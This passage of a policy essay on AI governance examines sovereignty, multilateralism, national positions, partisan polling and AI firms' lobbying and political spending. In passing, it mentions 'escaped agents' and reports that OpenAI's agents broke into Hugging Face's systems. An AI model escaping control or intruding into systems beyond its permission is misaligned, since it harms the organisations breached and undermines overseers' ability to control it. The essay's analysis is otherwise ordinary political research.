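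Neither form implies the other. A moral cosmopolitan can believe that people are safest when each state looks after its own citizens, just as someone can believe that all children matter equally and that each child is usually best off with its own parents. Conversely, the imaginary adviser Anna, who wants foreign inspectors in her country's data centres, may care only about her compatriots and see inspection as the best way to keep them alive. Pogge would spread authority over several levels, from the neighbourhood to the world, with none supreme. He rejects both a world state and the present system.

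### Why multilateralism is something else

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. The members are states, and the principles may concern how states treat one another more than how they treat people. In the UN General Assembly, for example, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Someone who counted each person equally would have trouble defending this equality between states.

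Companies, researchers and campaigners now attend many multilateral meetings on AI. Natorski argues that states still have the decisive role in setting the agenda and in negotiating and carrying out agreements, and that the resulting commitments are mostly non-binding.

Multilateral agreements can strengthen sovereignty. At the Security Council meeting, Algeria's foreign minister suggested that the UN Convention against Cybercrime could become a legal basis for states' sovereignty over their data. Under such a treaty, many states would promise to respect one another's authority.

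Multilateral and supranational rule-making differ in degree. A treaty may let members leave at a month's notice or bind them for decades, and it may require unanimity or allow majority decisions. A useful test for placing actors on the sovereignty axis is whether they would obey a decision they had voted against. EU governments accept this obligation for much of their AI law. Attending a UN conference does not require a government to accept it, so attendance is weak evidence that the government would pool authority.

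### The United States and China

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A month later, the United States wrote in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee, that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Kratsios rejected global governance of AI again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AFP reported in *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

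In these statements the United States defends its own legal authority, but the sovereignty it offers other countries is closer to self-reliance. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted to help allies and trading partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) linked the rejection of global governance to "the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

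The offer has some substance, because a data centre at home, under local law, gives a government more control than an account with a foreign cloud company. But the buyer would still depend on the United States for chips and replacements. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the export programme's aim as worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. A buyer could keep all its legal authority and still find that many practical questions about how its AI works had already been settled in the United States.

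The United States is also willing to work with groups of countries. Its Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and 34 other countries joined it that month in a statement on AI and growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. In both cases, the United States chose the partners and the terms. Earlier administrations went further. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and that the Biden administration led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. The present position is therefore the current administration's rather than a fixed national tradition.

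Kratsios also gave reasons that don't depend on sovereignty. He said that excessive regulation encourages centralisation and makes tyranny more likely, and he dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Ben, the adviser who fears extinction but opposes a treaty, would share Kratsios's view of the UN but not his dismissal of existential risk.

China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) studied 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and found that the diplomats presented it as the only legitimate place to make global rules. They tied AI most often to development, and very rarely to American or Western dominance. Yet in its position paper for the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, China asked for a framework based on "full respect for national policies and practices".

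A government can consistently hold both views if the global rules are broad, rest on consensus and leave enforcement to each state. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that the speeches left out surveillance, data governance and enforcement, and they consider this vagueness deliberate. Speeches alone can't establish intent, since diplomats from many countries prefer broad principles to precise duties. But given these omissions, we can infer little from China's support for UN governance about whether it would accept outside authority over its own AI industry.

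At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) doesn't name who might coerce them, but the definition suits China, whose products Washington discourages other countries from buying. The right is also narrow, because a country could be free to choose a Chinese model but unable to run its own copy if Beijing used its proposed export controls to withhold the weights.

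Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues see this as part of an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. China denies any conflict with the UN. At a briefing on 31 July, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the organisation and support for the UN process as parts of a single vision, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese state media.

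Whether the two are compatible depends on what the new organisation does. It needn't compete with the UN if it trains engineers and shares computing infrastructure. But if its members begin to write standards that others have to follow, it will look much like the "small circles" of rule-makers that Chinese diplomats condemn.

### The European Union

In the European Union's case, sovereignty can mean that of the member states or that of the Union as a whole. The member states have pooled much of their legal authority over AI, while the Union seeks independence from the rest of the world. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement its representative read out in Geneva, describes both "uniform risk-based AI rules across its single market" and an expansion of computing capacity to prepare for "a sovereign AI ecosystem".

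A nationalist in an EU member state may see the AI Act as a loss of sovereignty, while an official in Brussels sees it as the way Europe gains sovereignty. They disagree about which community should govern itself, and the official's preferred community is larger than a nation but much smaller than humanity. The fact that member states pool authority in the EU is therefore not evidence that the EU would hand the same powers to a world body. In Geneva, the EU offered to share its experience and called for multilateralism, but it did not propose that a higher body make binding rules.

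The EU's self-reliance also has limits. It joined the American-led Pax Silica in June, less than two weeks before it spoke in Geneva of a sovereign ecosystem. This may be sensible, since Europe can't replace its foreign chip suppliers quickly, but it means the EU is trying to reduce its dependence on the United States with American cooperation.

The EU also insisted in Geneva that the UN's scientific panel work free of outside pressure. Sovereignty was in dispute when governments debated the panel in 2025. According to CSIS, many stressed the right of states to shape it, while many Western states preferred independent experts chosen on merit. Letting governments choose the experts gives every state a claim to influence, including dictatorships, but if merit is the only criterion, most of the experts could come from the few countries with leading universities and laboratories.

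### India, Brazil and the African Union

Developing countries often use the same speech to ask for a greater voice in global rules and for technology of their own. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective global efforts on AI governance and standards and announced that India was building its own large language model. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan funds a supercomputer and models in Portuguese. In 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the BRICS group of emerging economies adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance and affirmed each country's right to set its own rules.

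The African Union's continental AI strategy, also from 2024, combines the same aims. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that AI needed a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and companies could do to everyone else. Somalia's president asked for clear global standards, but also for African data sovereignty and "homegrown" innovation, and warned of digital colonialism. According to Algeria, Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of the world's data storage and processing capacity.

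These governments want both a seat in international rule-making and AI of their own because they depend on foreign technology. A seat gives a country some influence over technology it can't build, and its own technology gives it something to fall back on if the rules turn out badly. The two requests would seem contradictory on a line from nationalist to globalist. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, opens by warning of dependence on foreign AI, some of it trained on these countries' own data, and objecting to a handful of large economies deciding how to govern it.

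A small country that spends its budget on a national AI model has less money left for regulators and diplomats, and the model may be obsolete in a year. Sharing computers with neighbouring countries would be cheaper, but each government would have to trust the others with some of the control it had hoped to gain.

### What happened in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of these governments, then, would want a global arrangement mainly to help them build and use AI, and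 only secondarily to restrain the laboratories.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports the co-chairs' conclusion that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform". This role falls far short of governing. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue to exchange views, not to negotiate treaties, and has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Even a government highly protective of its legal authority could therefore attend without risk. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai also left authority with national governments. It called for a balance between national interests and global well-being, which a moral cosmopolitan could welcome, but each government would decide how to strike that balance.

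### Should everyone affected have a say?

The main cosmopolitan argument for global AI rules rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them. A laboratory in California decides what its next model can do and which languages it handles well, and American officials decide whether to intervene. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job as a result, but she has no vote in American elections. Cosmopolitans conclude that the rules should come from a body that answers to everyone affected, since no national government does.

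In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) make a case of this kind for the UN. A few states and firms have AI capabilities whose consequences spread everywhere. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have none. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries were party to none of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Camelli and de Mooij argue that the UN can offer legitimacy because it includes everyone, and want the Dialogue to reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it.

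The argument has a gap, because the 118 are countries, and a government's seat gives its people, such as the worker in Manila, a say only if the government listens to them. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reported that advisers to the coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online, asked for a process that would "centre the voices of those most affected". More than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended in Geneva, but an organisation that can afford to send someone to Switzerland is not necessarily close to the people most affected.

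The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it also needs a limit. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone a little, but so do American interest rates and Chinese steel prices, and few people think the whole world should vote on those. Cosmopolitans can reply that each person's say should be proportional to their stake. The case for a global say is then strongest for risks of disasters that would kill people everywhere, and much weaker for rules on AI in job interviews.

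Many advocates of democracy object that global rules would be harder to control than national ones, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but could not vote out the head of a world AI agency. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations could not be fully democratic because the chain from citizens to decisions was too long. A cosmopolitan can answer that people in most countries now have no control over American AI policy, so even a long chain would be an improvement for them. National parliaments could also approve the rules, review them and keep the right to withdraw.

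The right to withdraw answers the objection from accountability well for an agency that sets reporting standards, but poorly for a ban on superintelligence, which would fail if a country could leave whenever it thought it was about to win. The objection is therefore strongest against the global rules where it matters most that no country can leave.

A global institution could also give strong states a way to dominate weak ones that looks legitimate. Russia's representative complained that the Security Council, the UN body with the most power to compel states, overrepresents the West, though Russia itself has a veto there. Camelli and de Mooij themselves worry that small states will end up negotiating with firms that have political influence because of their technical advantages.

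Supporters of global rules can point out that power is just as unequal without them. A small country has no vote in a club of rich countries or in a market with a few large sellers, whereas a treaty at least gives it something to cite when a stronger country misbehaves. But formal equality gives the countries that build frontier AI a reason to stay away if poorer countries can outvote them. CSIS thinks the American rejection has already made the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term. Weighting votes by computing power might bring the countries that build frontier AI back, but it would make the inequality part of the rules.

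Pluralists doubt that everyone should follow one set of rules, because societies disagree about privacy, free speech, religion and the role of the state. The American and Chinese governments both use versions of this argument. America's AI Action Plan criticizes international efforts that promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned in 2024 against judging everyone by one's own values.

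One reply is that the absence of global rules doesn't protect diversity either. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Security Council that leading models work less well in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, according to the United Nations transcript. People who use those models are therefore exposed to someone else's values even without a treaty. Another reply is to keep global rules few. A common rule against building biological weapons with AI would conflict with almost no society's traditions, and countries could still regulate speech and privacy as they liked. Camelli and de Mooij similarly propose shared minimum standards for documentation and disclosure that would leave national sovereignty intact.

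A moral cosmopolitan will be uncomfortable even with this compromise, because diversity among states differs from diversity among people. "Respect for national policies" protects a country from having foreign values imposed on it, but it also protects a government that uses AI to watch its own dissidents. Those dissidents may want the outside interference that their government calls a violation of sovereignty.

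## Left and right, and populism

Views about sovereignty are part of a wider set of political loyalties, but a party label may not be enough to predict a stance on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, left-right ideology made no difference to the rules people preferred. But "left" and "right" each combine positions on several issues, and those positions may predict different stances on AI.

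### What each division predicts

The economic left-right axis orders people by how much they want the state to intervene in markets and redistribute income. A separate cultural axis runs from liberal-internationalists, who favour personal freedom, diversity and cooperation with other countries, to traditional-nationalists, who favour established morality, order and the national community. A person can be left-wing on one axis and right-wing on the other, like a trade unionist who wants higher taxes on the rich and less immigration.

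The political scientist Cas Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology. Siding with the people against the elite doesn't determine a position on taxes or borders, so populists borrow the rest of their views from the left or the right.

| | Rules for AI firms at home | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | More | No clear prediction |
| Economic right | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Liberal-internationalist | No clear prediction | For |
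| Traditional-nationalist | For, where AI threatens families, faith or national jobs | Against any authority above the nation |
| Populist | Depends on who the elite is | Usually against |

Some populists see the elite as AI billionaires, and others see it as the officials and academics who want to regulate them. Both groups have reason to distrust international negotiators, who are only distantly accountable to voters. A left-wing populist could still want a treaty if they think it is the only way to control companies that operate worldwide.

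### What American voters tell pollsters

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, expected Democrats and Republicans to disagree about regulating AI, as they do about regulating business in general. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, and party identity had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Because they adjusted for ideology, this result doesn't rule out a difference between liberals and conservatives.

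Other pollsters have asked different questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a national panel, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) covers likely voters in one state, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a national AP-NORC poll. Fox News and the University of Maryland also asked about other countries. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes the Fox News poll, and the university's Program for Public Consultation published two surveys, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

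| Poll | What respondents chose or agreed with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI should be "strictly regulated" by the government | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |
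| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | About 75% | About 50% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Balara, May 2026 | The US should coordinate with other countries rather than act independently | About 60% | About 40% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | The US should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | 82% | 78% |
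| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | The US should work with other nations on a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% |

Most Republicans and most Democrats want more domestic regulation of AI, but the majorities are smaller among Republicans. Their priorities differ along the older divisions. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

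The last three rows are harder to reconcile. Only about 40 per cent of Republicans told Fox they wanted to coordinate with other countries, yet 78 per cent told the Maryland researchers they favoured a treaty. The difference in questions explains part of this gap. Fox made respondents choose between coordination and independence, whereas the Maryland researchers asked about one proposal at a time and did not explicitly require anyone to give up independence.

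Before answering, Maryland's respondents also read a briefing and then arguments for and against the treaty. In the 2025 survey, 65 per cent of Republicans were convinced by the argument that cheats would gain an advantage and that America should not restrict itself, while 81 per cent were convinced by the opposing argument that weapons operating entirely on their own are too risky. Seventy-five per cent of Republicans favoured the treaty, even after reading in the briefing that a UN agency would inspect members' weapons systems.

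The Maryland samples come from online panels that people volunteer to join, and only about 8 per cent of those invited took part, so the participants may be unusually willing to hear both sides. The two results are still compatible. Many Republicans seem to prefer national independence in principle but accept a particular treaty when someone explains it to them. In a real ratification campaign, they would hear about the treaty from party leaders rather than from a balanced briefing, so the Fox figure is probably the better guide to where opinion would start.

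Party affiliation is also a poor proxy for populism, because both parties have populist and establishment wings. The campaign group Demand Progress asked a question closer to populism in a poll reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. Some 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy.

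The wording of poll questions matters here too. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, concluded that voters see AI as another way for the elite to rig the economy. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, objects that the firm asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. The objection is fair, because someone who wants both to help workers and to encourage companies has no option, and respondents are given the populist story before they have offered it themselves.

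### Is AI the new globalisation?

Resentment over jobs lost to foreign competition helped right-wing populists in several countries, so job losses from AI might help them too. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested whether people judge AI and globalization in the same way in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring changed employment and prices. Respondents cared at least as much about prices as about jobs in every scenario, which suggests they weighed similar benefits and harms in both cases. They still preferred AI to offshoring, and Democrats did so most strongly.

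*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024) described Democrats as generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, and Republicans as more sceptical when it threatened jobs. People who expected AI to replace workers leaned conservative. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, they were also more likely to want both immigration restrictions and taxes on robots. A robot tax is an unusual demand from the economic right, but it makes sense for someone whose main concern is protecting fellow citizens' jobs.

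By 2026 Democrats seemed to have become more worried about AI than Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for employment. One possible reason is that Donald Trump had become AI's most prominent supporter and voters changed their opinions of it to match their feelings about him. Another is that people, especially Democrats, view AI more favourably when asked to compare it with offshoring than when asked about AI alone. Magistro described public attitudes as "still very malleable". Party is a weak basis for a lasting classification if the more worried party can change within two years.

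AI also lacks the foreign culprit that made globalisation useful to nationalists. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports an experiment by Leonardo Baccini, Costin Ciobanu and Krzysztof Pelc, in which 3,500 Americans read about 1,000 layoffs caused by offshoring, automation or bankruptcy. Both offshoring and automation made people want politicians to step in, but only offshoring increased the demand for leaders who would use force or ignore the rules. Politicians could still give voters a foreign culprit by blaming Chinese AI.

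Outside North America, optimism about science and technology may be a better guide to people's views on AI than party or ideology. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries, found that such general optimism was the strongest predictor of whether people thought AI good or bad for humanity. It exists on both the left and the right, among supporters of free markets and of state planning.

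### European parties

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024, when parties in Europe and America were saying little about AI. About 64 per cent of those who read no political message wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a made-up pessimistic political statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

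The statements tended to bring people's views closer together, because optimists reacted more to the pessimistic one and pessimists to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this is why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, had left AI alone. The results were similar in all three countries. They predate most of the recent fights over data centres and escaped agents, so they show only that AI had not yet divided voters on familiar political lines.

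In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The centre-right, social-democratic, liberal and Green groups all backed it. Ambassadors from all 27 member states had approved the text the month before, including those of Giorgia Meloni's Italy and Viktor Orbán's Hungary, whose governments campaigned at home against interference from Brussels.

A final vote on a negotiated text hides earlier disagreements. In June 2023 the centre-right tried and failed to let police use live facial recognition in exceptional cases, such as the search for a missing child. That dispute followed the cultural axis, setting order against civil liberties, and it would not show up on a scale from more to less regulation. The ambassadors' unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no government could have vetoed the law alone. But it does show that nationalist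 leaders don't resist every supranational rule.

### The same split in both parties

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps among American conservatives. Sceptics, who are often religious or populist, worry about workers, children, local communities and the power of a tiny elite. Techno-optimists, many of them investors, want fast development and a federal law to stop states from regulating AI. They are the smallest camp, but they are wealthy and have allies in the White House. Most elected Republicans fall between the two and usually side with business.

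In an essay for the magazine UnHerd, Hausenloy (2025), a co-author of the MAGIC plan, adds the national-security hawks, some of whom want to speed up American development and others to obstruct China's. He argues that obstruction becomes more attractive to officials the more they fear losing control of AI, since there is no point in winning a race that ends in disaster.

Democrats have similar divisions, although their factions attract less attention while the party is out of the White House.

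| | On the right | On the left |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly to the industry | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024 |
| Populist | Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley | Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Defending families or communities | Institute for Family Studies | Environmental justice groups |
| National security | Mike Waltz, a former national security adviser | Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser |

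The match is loose, because Newsom signed a milder safety law a year after his veto and the two groups in the third row worry about different harms. The Institute for Family Studies fights attempts to override state AI laws (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*), while environmental justice groups object mainly to pollution from data centres near Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But leaders of both parties have to manage one faction that wants to confront AI companies and another that wants to keep the companies' support. When progressives pressed Democratic leaders in December 2025 to oppose the override, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, avoided taking a position.

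### A Senate vote, a statement and 41 local ballots

People often cite three events as proof that AI unites left and right.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Eichen and colleagues. Six weeks earlier, the House had passed the bill with a version of the moratorium by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic votes. Neither vote measures opinion on AI, because House members were voting on taxes and health care, and the moratorium was certain to fail by the time the Senate voted, when even Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it.

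The vote shows that hardly any senator wanted to be seen defending the moratorium, but not that 99 senators wanted strict rules, because some were protecting their states' right to decide. That motive could also lead people to oppose international rules, since someone who thinks Washington is too remote to regulate AI will probably think the same of the United Nations.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

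The list shows that people almost anywhere on the economic and cultural axes can want superintelligence banned, but it can't show how common that view is in any party, because the signatories chose to sign and the organisers had strong reason to seek out unlikely allies. The text also doesn't say who would enforce the ban. That question would divide Robinson, who has spent much of her career in and around the UN, from Bannon, who has spent much of his attacking institutions like it, and leaving it out allowed both to sign.

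The November 2026 ballots involved far more people. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states (other counts run to 45). Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

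Some coverage exaggerated what the others had done. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests bans in all ten states, but the article reports at least six. Many measures apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, did pass outright bans, each with more than three quarters of the vote.

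Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 per cent between early spring and summer 2026, while the Democratic share rose from 57 to 69 per cent. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found similar concerns in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas.

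These towns were not typical, however. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) notes that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where people already objected. The main complaints were about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A person can vote against a data centre for those reasons while using a chatbot every day and having no opinion about superintelligence. Moving the data centre to another county or country also wouldn't change what its computers do. The ballots are good evidence that many Americans will defy technology companies and the president over something that affects their town, but they provide almost no evidence of Americans' views on an AI treaty.

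### Restraint at home and authority abroad

Populists who agree about AI companies can disagree about how to deal with other countries. Sanders and Bannon both want to stop superintelligence, but Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI. Hawley, who has made opposition to AI a growing part of his politics, is closer to Bannon. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to end AI trade and joint AI research between the United States and China.

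Hawley and Bannon want to restrain AI companies and exclude foreigners for the same reason, which is to let Americans decide what happens to them. A treaty would undermine that goal if it let foreign inspectors or a UN agency overrule Congress. Sanders also distrusts billionaires, but he sees them as a common enemy of American and foreign workers. Unlike populism, the cultural axis predicts this difference.

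The prediction can still fail. Meloni leads a nationalist party, but in her speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023 she called for global governance mechanisms to keep AI within ethical limits. A "mechanism" could be as weak as a yearly conference, so her speech doesn't show that she would accept binding rules. Religion can also pull conservatives away from nationalism. The American Conservative reports that sceptics on the right welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the papal encyclical that warned about AI. An earlier pope had asked for a binding treaty, which Catholics who oppose global institutions on principle may find hard to accept.

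The right is divided over AI companies, but each of its camps has its own reason to oppose a treaty. Investors dislike regulation, populists dislike foreign authority, and hawks expect China to cheat. Some hawks might accept an agreement with strong inspections, and some populists might accept one that left enforcement to each country, but few investors would want either.

This matters because a bill to restrain AI companies needs at most 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, while a treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. Senators like Hawley could cast the deciding votes to pass the bill and then to defeat the treaty.

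## What firms and governments say and what they do

An actor's stated position is what it says it wants, and its revealed position is what its spending, lobbying, votes and conduct suggest it wants. If a senator promises to restrain AI companies, voters can compare that promise with the senator's eventual vote on a bill. Companies and presidents leave a less clear record of speeches, meetings, donations and product launches. Economists also infer preferences from choices, but a choice only reveals a preference among the available options, so someone who takes the bus every day may still want a railway.

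### Evidence ranked by cost

An act is good evidence of what an actor wants if it would have been too expensive for an actor who wanted something else.

| Evidence | Usual cost to the actor | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and open letters | Almost nothing | Speakers adapt to their audience |
| Consultation responses | Some staff time | Companies expect officials to publish them |
| Private lobbying | Staff time and goodwill | Few records become public |
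| Political spending | Money | Donors may want access or have other aims |
| Compliance with commitments | Changes in how the company works | It might have made them anyway |
| Forgone revenue or delay | Sales, and ground lost to competitors | The product may not have been ready |

This order is only approximate. Private lobbying deserves more weight than its cost suggests, because a company that doesn't expect the public to hear has less reason to say things for show. By contrast, the businesses that told the European Commission in 2020 that mandatory requirements were important only had to tick a box.

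How much a cost burdens an actor also depends on the actor's means. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 US elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). That is a huge sum for a congressional campaign, but less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry is investing in infrastructure.

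### The rules OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that advanced AI should be licensed, and that developers should test models before release and publish the results (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents showing what OpenAI had told European officials in private. In 2022 the company had argued that the planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

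The documented lobbying on the Act's wording came months before the Senate hearing, so OpenAI may have changed its mind. It could also have wanted licences for very capable future systems while thinking that GPT-3 did not need strict rules. However, in the same month as the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum. On this evidence, OpenAI supported regulation in general more readily than it supported the Act.

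OpenAI's position on state AI regulation changed in 2026. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum, February 2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules. OpenAI later supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

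In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, and would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which he said OpenAI had declined to endorse before the recent jump in AI capabilities.

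Support for named bills is better evidence than a general call for licences, because a reader can check what the bills would require. But the legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could help only by discouraging a veto. OpenAI asked California to make developers notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. This request is stronger evidence, because the duty would have applied to OpenAI itself after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may have had other motives. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer one predictable national law to a different law in each state.

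### Super PACs and whose money they spend

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future runs a network of these committees, and so does Public First, which wants stricter AI rules. Money also comes from the companies, their executives and their staff. Several of the sums below come from *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) and *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times).

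| Giver | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | $65 million announced |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a non-profit | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's super PACs | $1 million |
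| Anthropic employees | Public First's super PACs | $2.15 million in one quarter |
| OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | Over $200,000 pledged |

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes the Brockmans' gift as personal and states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that no outside group speaks for it. Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give another $25 million, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to do so and called the group a distraction for the company.

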